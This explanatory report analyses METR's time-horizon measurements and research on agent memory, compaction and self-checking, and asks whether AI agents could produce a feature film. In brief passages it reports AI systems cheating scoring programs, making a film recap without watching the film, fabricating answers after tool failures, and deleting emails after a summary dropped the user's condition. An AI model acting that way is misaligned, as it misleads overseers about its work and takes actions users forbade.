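On the Remote Labor Index, agents did about as well on projects that had taken professionals a long time as on quick ones. On software tasks, however, agents fail more often the longer the task takes a person. METR uses this pattern to express a model's ability as a length of time, and the latest figures are close to a working week. The crew of *Hell Grind* put in at least 1,680 person-hours, or 42 working weeks. An agent's calculated chance of getting through that much work ranges from one in 43 to one in several trillion, depending on assumptions that can't be tested using METR's published curves.

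### From human times to the 50% point

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced METR's method, which has five steps:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents.
2. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours long. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or a time from quality testing.
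3. An agent attempts each task six times, within limits on tokens and time, and a program scores each attempt.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
5. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as follows:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

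Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours. The number α is higher for more capable models, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) hours.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and β is 0.69, which means that the odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. The odds are 1 to 1 at 40 hours, 2 to 1 at 20 hours and 4 to 1 at 10 hours. Odds of 4 to 1 mean an 80% chance, so the 80% horizon is 10 hours. METR cautions that its 80% horizons aren't fully independent of its 50% horizons, because both come from the same two-parameter curve.

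METR stresses that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can act alone. The two weeks that Carlini's agents spent on their compiler therefore can't be compared with a horizon of one week.

METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do a professional's day of work. The people it times are new to the task, like a freelancer or a new employee, so someone who knows the project would be faster. The tasks are unusually tidy, with clear goals that a program can check. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole, which is how audiences judge films.

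### Running out of difficult tasks

METR can locate the 50% point only with tasks that the agent often fails. In January 2026 it enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. With the larger suite, it estimated the 50% point for Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes, but the confidence interval still ran from under 3 hours to over 12.

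As models improved, small choices in the analysis began to matter more. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake had lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less. On 8 May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The strongest models completed so many of the tasks that the curve crossed 50% success where there was hardly any data.

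Cheating can also distort the results, because an agent may satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for such attempts, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score. Gemini 3.1 Pro did something similar when it made its film recap without looking at the film, but in that case the human graders didn't notice either.

### The November 2026 update

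METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In the update's full title, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

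Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) credits these figures to The Information. The figures fit METR's earlier results fairly well. Going from Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes to 40 hours takes just under three doublings, or ten and a half months at that pace, and METR first published a figure for Opus 4.5 in December 2025. But most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so "a work week" is approximate.

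The models did less well on tasks that require judgment. In one, METR's staff scored AI evaluations that the models had designed. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These findings are consistent if a design can reach the bar without being worth using, which is how Faisal reads them, but neither report explains where METR set the bar. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

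One likely reason is how companies train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well when a program can quickly check the answer. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, such as when choosing a research direction. A director's choice of ending has both problems, and nobody can tell whether it works until people have watched the film up to that point.

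These results are weak evidence about film-making. METR had only a few judgment tasks, and Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. But scoring an argument resembles reviewing a rough cut more than fixing a program does, and Opus 5.5's improvement suggests that models' weakness on judgment tasks is not permanent.

### A constant risk of failure

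METR's curve gives the chance of success at each task length but doesn't explain why longer tasks fail more often. The simplest explanation is that every additional minute of work brings the same risk of a fatal mistake. The philosopher Toby Ord showed in 2025 that this explains METR's original data well, as Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, recounts. The formula is the same as for radioactive decay:

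S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

An agent's 50% horizon is the length of task, measured in the hours a person would need, that it completes half the time. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a constant chance of failing per hour of the task, it completes a quarter of 80-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take about 13 hours. A production of 1,680 hours is 42 times the 50% horizon, so the agent's chance of completing it is 2^(−42), or about one in 4.4 trillion.

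This number depends heavily on the formula. Ord changed his mind in 2026 and concluded that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate", because their risk of failure seems to decline as a task goes on. The Weibull curve, S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^κ), is a common way to describe a declining risk, where a κ below 1 means the risk falls. Zhao cites estimates of κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. The table compares these Weibull curves with the constant-risk curve and the METR-style curve from the earlier example. All four have a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

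| Assumed curve | 80% horizon | Chance of success at 1,680 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 13 hours | 1 in 4.4 trillion |
| Weibull, κ = 0.9 | 11 hours | 1 in 500 million |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 6 hours | 1 in 680 |
| Odds halve when length doubles | 10 hours | 1 in 43 |

The constant-risk curve and the last curve have similar 80% horizons, but their predictions for 1,680 hours differ by a factor of about 100 billion. It would be hard to tell the two curves apart by testing on tasks of up to 40 hours.

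Zhao shows that even perfect data of this kind couldn't establish whether the risk of failure falls during a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 hours on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the others, and the risk never changes within any task. Its overall success rate is 72% on 10-hour tasks, 41% on 40-hour tasks and 37% on 50-hour tasks. It looks as if 28% of attempts fail in the first ten hours, but only 10% of those that reach hour 40 fail in the next ten. The risk seems to fall because almost all the successes on long tasks come from the easier tasks.

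METR's repeated runs provide more information because they show whether an agent keeps failing on the same tasks. An anonymous paper that Zhao discusses used these runs to correct for differences in difficulty. It found that the risk of failure rises as a task goes on, the opposite of Ord's second conclusion. But that result depends on an assumption about how difficulty varies with task length, which can't be tested with METR's data.

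All these readings also assume that the beginning of a long task is as easy as a short task. Zhao tested this in four experiments with two open models on an artificial task that a program could check step by step. When the task required twice as many steps, the models made more mistakes on the first steps, even though those steps were the same in both versions. Much of the effect came from the models having to look things up in longer lists. If the same happens in film-making, the opening scene of a feature could be harder for an agent than the same scene in a short film, because the agent has to keep track of a longer script and more characters.

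### Checking and trying again

A film crew divides 1,680 hours of work into parts, checks each part and redoes what failed, so it doesn't have to start again after a mistake.

Dividing a production into parts doesn't by itself improve an agent's chance of finishing it. If an agent with a constant risk of failure splits the work into 168 parts of ten hours each, it has an 84% chance of completing each part, but only a one in 4.4 trillion chance of completing them all on the first try. Retrying failed parts improves those odds, provided that a check catches every failure and each new attempt has the same 84% chance.

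| Attempts allowed per part | Chance of completing all 168 parts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4.4 trillion |
| 2 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 4 | 90% |

The extra work is small because the agent would need only about 1.2 attempts per part on average. Carlini's agents could do something close to this for software because they had his test suites.

A film-making agent doesn't have such a reliable check. If its reviews miss one failure in ten, about three of the finished film's 168 parts will be faulty, however many times it can retry. The chance that none will be faulty is about 4%. In the weaker films that Xu and colleagues examined, the agents' reviews missed far more than one fault in ten.

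A program that fails one of METR's tests usually gets no credit, whereas a film can succeed with a few faulty parts, depending on which parts they are. Viewers might not notice a badly drawn street in the background, but they will notice if the agent never worked out why the villain confesses.

New attempts also tend to repeat old failures. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, a second attempt raises its chance of succeeding at least once from 50% to only 58%. If attempts were independent, that chance would rise to 75%. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of the sets of runs on a task, either every run succeeded or every run failed, compared with the 60% they would expect if runs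 were independent.

Snider's failed shots followed the same pattern. A filmmaker can at least replace a failed shot with an easier one, which METR's tasks don't allow.

### One long task or many short ones

METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before. METR doesn't treat a set of independent jobs as one long task. Searching a ten-million-word document for a few facts doesn't qualify, for example, because many people could each search a section.

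A film contains work of both kinds.

| Part of the production | What it depends on | Whether many agents could share it |
|---|---|---|
| Plot and script | Every earlier scene and the planned ending | Only with a detailed common outline |
| Reference pictures | The script and a common visual style | Yes |
| Clips | Storyboard, reference pictures, neighbouring clips | Mostly |
| Finding visible faults | The clip, the storyboard, neighbouring clips | Yes |
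| Editing | All the clips | One scene at a time, until someone has to balance the whole |
| Judging pace and story | The complete cut | No |

Generating clips from a finished storyboard is like searching sections of the document, while editing the whole film is more like debugging. If the editor moves the discovery of a letter from scene 30 to scene 12, the heroine learns its contents 18 scenes earlier, so her surprise in scene 20 no longer makes sense and the quarrel in scene 25 may need a new cause.

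The recorded work on *Hell Grind* lasted 14 days, or 112 hours at eight hours a day, which is a rough upper limit on the length of any chain of dependent steps in it. That is probably a better length to put into the formulas than 1,680 hours. With a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the chance of success is 14% if the hourly risk of failure is constant and 26% if the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles.

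These figures aren't forecasts either. The 112 hours may leave out writing the script, which is one of the hardest parts to divide. A single director may also have to keep track of everyone else's work, which adds time that isn't counted in any individual part. But the change from trillions-to-one odds to 14% shows that the first number came almost entirely from treating shared work as one unbroken task and had little to do with films.

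### Errors in the human times

The 40 hours are uncertain too. METR's human times come from a few successful attempts per task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed human attempts raises models' horizons by 28 to 47%. It also found that if METR's times were consistently too long or too short by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3.

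An error of that size would put a 40-hour horizon between 17 and 92 hours. With a constant risk of failure, the chance of completing a 112-hour task would be between 1% and 43%. The speed of progress is more certain, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all tasks equally shifts every model's horizon together, so it doesn't change the trend. ErnestScribbler notes that the doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but the available data can't test this.

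Nguyen and Fithian questioned METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They fitted a flexible curve to METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicts success on tasks left out of the fitting somewhat better than METR's does.

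This matters most for older models, since the estimates for the strongest ones hardly change. But Nguyen and Fithian point out that beyond the longest current tasks, there may be other ranges where difficulty barely rises with task length, or rises sharply. If 100-hour tasks turn out to be hardly more difficult than 40-hour ones, horizons will jump without much improvement in the models. If they require some ability that shorter tasks don't, progress could stall.

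At one doubling every 3.6 months, a 40-hour horizon would reach 112 hours in about five months and 1,680 hours in about 19 months, around the middle of 2028. The trend has held up well so far, but it may not continue. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four reasonable models of progress to METR's data and found that they matched past results equally well but gave very different forecasts.

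### From software to films

METR's tasks are mostly about software, and none of these corrections accounts for that. METR has found similar growth in time horizons in other fields, but the horizons themselves differ greatly in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A model with a 40-hour horizon in software could have a horizon of a few minutes or several hundred hours in some part of film-making.

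Even work inside AI companies gives much lower figures. The investor Ramez Naam collected data that OpenAI and Google had published about tasks their own staff give to AI. According to Faisal, Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares these with METR-style horizons estimated from the models' scores on other benchmarks, which are roughly six hours for Google (41 times as long) and nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long).

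The comparison is rough because the longer horizons are extrapolations and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. Employees' requests often depend on knowledge that the model doesn't have, and people disagree about how much of the gap reflects a lack of ability. But a film brief is more like an employee's request than a METR task, since much of what the person wants isn't written down.

A horizon is also useful only where human time predicts how often AI succeeds. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak relationship when it applied its method to video-understanding tasks. A later study by Mertens and colleagues found that human time was a poor predictor across a broad range of office and other paid work. An agent may take minutes to write software that would take a person a week, yet fail to notice that the hero's scar has changed sides in a feature film, which the same person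 could do in the roughly two hours it takes to watch.

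## Experiments on forgetting and on checking one's own work

An agent that misses a scar on the wrong cheek may have forgotten which cheek the script specified, or it may have the script in front of it and still not see the mistake in the picture. Better notes would fix only the first problem. In a real production it is often hard to tell which one happened, as when Snider's agents only partly carried out his 400 lines of notes. Researchers have tested memory and checking separately on smaller, more artificial tasks, though mostly with models older than the best ones of December 2026.

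### Finding a fact in a long text

The easiest way to measure context rot is to hide a fact in a long text and ask for it. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models on questions about documents, once with 32,000 tokens of text and once with 128,000. The median model scored 10.4 percentage points lower with the longer text, though one model's score did not drop. Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.3, which were already old, had some of the largest drops, at over 25 points.

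Newer models did better in a test in *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026). Eliav generated an encyclopedia of an invented universe, so the answers could not be in any model's training data, and asked questions such as the name of a particular star. Up to about 64,000 tokens, all five models got at least 98% right. At the greatest length, between 370,000 and 510,000 tokens depending on the format, Gemini 3.5 Flash got at least 93% right, while Claude Sonnet 5 got between 67% and 87%. In one format, three quarters of Sonnet's errors were refusals to answer, which do less harm than wrong answers because an agent can go back and look up the answer.

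A 100-page screenplay of about 20,000 words takes up less than 30,000 tokens, so an agent could probably reread the whole script without losing much. The record of the production is much longer, and it is full of old versions, which may matter more than its length. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), a single statement that gave a conflicting value for the same fact multiplied the loss in accuracy by between 9 and 110, while the text's length alone explained little. If a coat is green in the first storyboard and grey in the third, deleting the first storyboard may therefore be safer than shortening everything. But the five models in that study had at most 3 billion parameters, and much larger models may be better at ignoring old drafts.

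### Long lists of rules

Eliav also asked the models to write a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules covered things like the number of paragraphs and the exact closing sentence, and the rest required or banned particular words. A program checked every rule. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40, and none with 80. No other model followed all 80 rules in more than 2% of its essays.

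If Sonnet's errors were independent, these figures would imply that it broke 0.6% of the rules in the 10-rule essays, 1.4% with 20 rules and 3.5% with 40. So a longer list seems to make the model more likely to break each rule, as well as giving it more rules to break. Part of the increase may come from the task, since dozens of required words are hard to fit into one short essay.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models with up to 12 constraints. Each added constraint reduced compliance with rules about a text's structure about twice as much as compliance with rules about its words. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), rewriting the list of rules more clearly helped weak models a lot but strong ones little or not at all.

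An agent doesn't have to satisfy a director's 400 notes all at once, so these tests probably overstate the difficulty of working through them. The tests better match the prompt for a single shot, which may have to specify two faces, two costumes, the light, the lens, the movement and a line of dialogue.

### Many steps with the plan supplied

A production plan is of little use if the agent makes mistakes carrying it out. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated the ability to carry out a plan by using a task that needs no planning. The model gets a dictionary that assigns numbers to many common words. It then receives words one after another and must keep a running total of their numbers.

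If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is:

H = ln s / ln p

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a 69-step job without a mistake. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to 693 steps, so a small gain in accuracy lets a model finish much longer jobs.

The real models did worse than the formula predicted because their accuracy fell as they went on. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first word, but its chance of giving a correct total fell below 50% within 15 words. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with sets in which a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the models made, and this was true of larger models too.

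Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did avoid it. Reasoning also greatly increased how many steps a model could do in one go. GPT-5 handled 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, which works out to about one error in 10,000 steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet handled 432. Both models are long out of date, so adding up numbers is unlikely to be what limits an agent now.

*LEAD* (2026) reports that accuracy fell as sequences got longer, even when each step was simple, and that the task had to be divided to get stable results. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a system that kept going through a million steps by dividing the task, checking for errors locally and taking votes. Voting alone seems to help much less, since Sinha and colleagues found that taking the majority answer of several attempts only slightly increased the number of steps their models could complete. It would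 also help little with a clip if every voter missed the same fault.

### What a summary leaves out

When the context window fills up, most scaffolds, like the AI Village's, have the model write a summary and continue from it, which engineers call compaction. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a summary as a prediction about what the rest of the session will need, and that prediction can be wrong.

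Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, tested how well an agent could continue a task from a summary of its history. They used 200 tasks that the agent had solved three times out of three. They stopped the agent partway through each task, had a model compress the history to a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue from the summary. The agent solved 56.7% of the tasks on average across twelve summarising models, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve. In some failures, the summary left out information and the agent repeated work until it ran out of moves. In others, the summary stated a guess as fact and the agent stopped too soon.

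The test was fairly harsh because the agent could take only as many further actions as the original run had needed, which left it no time to rediscover anything. A task solved three times in a row might also fail on a fourth attempt even without compaction, so the true loss is probably somewhat smaller than measured.

The effect of compressing the agent's history depended on where the agent had kept its progress. On information searches, success fell from 53% when the compression came a quarter of the way through to 35% when it came at three quarters. On programming tasks, it rose from 64% to 86%, because most of the work was already in the files. Even with no history, an agent that took over a program at the three-quarter mark succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 16% if it had to start again with the same number of moves. A film is more like a program in this respect, since the storyboard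 and clips stay on disk, but the agent's reasons for rejecting a take are saved only if it writes them down.

When an agent summarises its earlier work, it is more likely to lose instructions about how to work than the work itself. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same on long programming and research tasks whether they summarised often or rarely. But the instructions for one set of tasks included three rules against cheating, and on average the first summary left out about one of them and the tenth left out about two, even though the request for a summary explicitly said to keep constraints. Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules per summary, while the older GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7.

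Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions that real users had given to programming agents. Summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. By analogy, a summary of a film project would probably be much more likely to lose "never show the creature's face" than "include a storm at sea." In an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. The agent obeyed until a summary left out the condition, and then deleted ten emails.

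A scaffold could prevent much of this by putting the original brief, which is short, back into the context after every summary. Later decisions are harder to protect, and notes in a separate memory can go stale. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) reports that when a user had revised a value, the scaffold Hermes kept the old one in 27 to 47% of cases.

### Showing a checklist and enforcing it

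Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested how much a checklist helps. An agent ran a 10-step procurement project over 44 messages. The user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one, and mentioned finished steps in ways that might lead the agent to repeat them. A run counted as a success only if the agent carried out every step it should have and none that it shouldn't. The table gives the success rates for Qwen3-235B.

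| What the agent received | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% | 80% |
| An accurate checklist with every message | 55% | 80% |
| A direct instruction, such as "already done" | 84% | 88% |
| The instruction, plus software that blocks wrong actions | 98% | 95% |

Without reasoning, the model often read that a step was done and did it again anyway. Its success rate rose to 70% when it kept its own list, even though nobody checked the list for errors. With reasoning, the differences between neighbouring rows were too small to be reliable, but on a harder project of 15 steps the checklist raised success from 63% to 88%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, succeeded in all 32 runs with reasoning and only the conversation to work from. Checklists may therefore matter less as models improve, at least for projects this small.

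This supports storing each of a director's notes as a separate item and keeping the agent from finishing while any remain open. Even a well-timed reminder can help. In *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), an agent declared a job complete with one item outstanding, then finished that item after the scaffold sent a reminder.

Enforcement depends on an accurate record. When Zhang and colleagues introduced about two errors per project into the stored record, success fell from 98% to 41%. In another test, the agent had to judge from a free-text description whether an action was due. Showing the agent the record worked best (77%), and enforcing the software's judgment lowered the result to 70–72%. Software can't confirm that clip 212 is now frightening, only that it has a new version.

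### Errors that arrive without an error message

Agents recover well from failures that a tool reports. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how much worse they do when the tool doesn't report the failure. Six models worked through 24 tasks such as booking travel and managing files, and in most trials the software deliberately made one tool call fail. In some trials the tool returned an explicit error, and in others it returned a plausible wrong result, such as a number that was off by 20 to 60% or a list with an item missing.

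The agents flagged the explicit errors as a problem in 91.3% of trials and the wrong results in 58.8%. They also flagged a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked, so they may have flagged some of the wrong results by chance. Kraishan told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly after every call whether the result was as expected. The share of wrong results they flagged went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Models that reasoned before acting had a flagging rate for faults 9.3 percentage points lower than related models that did not.

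Kraishan counted a fault as noticed only if the agent wrote something about it, so agents may have noticed faults more often than the rates show. The models tested, which also included DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, are well behind current ones. But agents making a film would normally face the same situation, because a video generator returns a clip in the same way whether the right or the wrong person is speaking.

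In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents confidently invented an answer in between 6 and 26% of runs with a tool failure. They seem especially prone to this when a tool returns only part of the data, in which case the share reached 38%.

Letting an agent say that it doesn't know can reduce its errors. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes agents that received a warning about a suspect result and usually gave a number anyway. A short prompt that allowed "cannot be determined" as an answer cut their wrong answers from 70.1% to 18.2%. A film-making agent could likewise mark a soundtrack as unchecked instead of approving it, but with no person to ask, it would still have to decide whether to deliver the film.

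### Seeing faults in video

*Artifact-Bench* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on AI-generated videos at five frames per second. Four human experts answered the same questions.

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human experts | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a real video from a generated one | 74.0% | 93.6% | 50% |
| Pick the more realistic of two generated videos | 48.6% | 86.4% | 50% |
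| Select every fault present from a list of six | 9.8% | 80.3% | About 2% |

The result for pairs matters most to an agent making a film, because it constantly has to choose between takes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, did no better than chance on pairs. The faults it had to find were often small or brief. In one clip a paddle passed through the hull of a boat, and in another two footballs became one and then two again. Larger models of the same family were not reliably better, and neither were models that reasoned before answering.

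These results are from May 2026, and Tang and colleagues tested no Claude or GPT models. In tests by Xu and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash, a later model, agreed with trained raters 72% of the time on which of two complete films was better. That may reflect real progress, but two whole films also tend to differ in more ways than two versions of one shot, which could make the better one easier to pick. *Verus-Insight* (2026) introduces a test closer to what an editor needs, in which people marked when each fault appears and where in the frame.

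### Hearing faults and judging time

There is less evidence on sound, mainly the 15 films in which Gemini 4 Argon missed a delay between picture and sound. The silent films differ because a program could have measured their volume.

None of these experiments tests whether a model can judge how long something lasts. Evidence from actual work suggests that models do this poorly, including Snider's 49-minute storyboard and the editing agents that misplaced the start of a defect by 15 seconds or more. A model also has no clock of its own, so it can tell how much time has passed only if the scaffold or a tool gives it the time. This may be part of why so many agents in the tests by Diao and colleagues started their final render too late.

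Clocks and measurements would easily fix much of this. A program can measure the length of a pause and the time left before the deadline, but whether a four-second pause is too long depends on the scene.

### Finding the cause of a mistake

Feedback from outside helps models correct themselves. In *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* (2026), a program that checked plans against formal rules raised the share of workable plans by up to 16.5 percentage points. Sinha and colleagues found that asking models to verify their own answers did not fully stop errors from causing more errors. The critic agent in the Remote Labor Index falls between these two methods because it is a separate reviewer but has no formal rules to apply.

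Where the agent starts the repair also matters. In *PIVOT*, Zhang, Popa and colleagues (2026) had agents find the earliest step that the evidence didn't support, keep everything before it and redo only what came after. In the best case, this nearly doubled the share of requirements they met. If a scar appeared on the wrong cheek, the agent would go back to the reference picture and leave the script unchanged.

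### How many faulty clips survive

A simple model shows how these weaknesses combine. Suppose a film has 800 clips and 20% of them, or 160, are faulty. The agent reviews the whole film several times. If each review catches a share d of the remaining faults and a share r of the repairs work, the number of faulty clips after n reviews is:

F = 160 × (1 − d × r)ⁿ

If each review catches half the remaining faults and every repair works, 80 faulty clips remain after one review and 20 after three. The expected number falls below one after eight reviews. Each of the other rows in the table changes one or two assumptions.

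| Assumption | After 1 review | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every repair works | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| One repair in five fails | 96 | 58 | 35 |
| Half the repairs fail | 120 | 90 | 68 |
| A quarter of the faulty shots can never be repaired | 100 | 70 | 55 |
| One repair in five fails, and the agent also replaces 10% of the good clips | 109 | 79 | 62 |
| The agent always sees half of the faults and never sees the rest | 80 | 80 | 80 |

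If new clips are as likely to be faulty as the first ones, about one in five of an agent's repairs will fail. Snider saw a higher failure rate because shots that had failed once tended to fail again.

If false alarms lead the agent to replace a tenth of the good clips at every review, and a fifth of the replacements are faulty, each review adds new faults. The total then never falls below about 38, however many reviews the agent does.

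The first and last rows both show 80 faulty clips after one review, but the last row doesn't improve after that. It is probably more realistic for visual faults, because a model that can't detect a paddle passing through a boat on the first viewing is unlikely to detect it on the third. A different model might, if it misses different faults. An agent can't tell from its own reports which case it is in, because the number of faults it finds falls in both.

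### What better memory would fix

Some of the faults in long productions would mostly disappear if agents kept better records. Others would remain even with a perfect record.

| Fault | What the agent lacks | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| It uses music in a scene that the brief wanted silent | Memory | Restore the brief after every summary |
| It leaves half of a list of corrections undone | Memory, or a reason to continue | Keep each item open until it passes a check |
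| A character wears a coat from an abandoned draft | Memory | Delete old versions from the record |
| The narration runs past the end of the scene | Measurement | Have a program compare the lengths |
| A line comes from the wrong character's mouth | Perception | A better reviewing model |
| A chase has no tension | Taste | Unknown |

The remedies for forgetting are ordinary software, and the newest models already need them less. The evidence on forgetting is also the most recent. *CompAct-Bench* included Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, while the tests of silent failures and of faults in video used models that are now several versions old. Agents may therefore have become better at noticing faults than those tests suggest.

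The clip model doesn't account for taste. A chase can be dull even though every clip in it is sound, because the shots are in the wrong order or the audience already knows who escapes. None of its clips would be counted among the 160 flawed ones.
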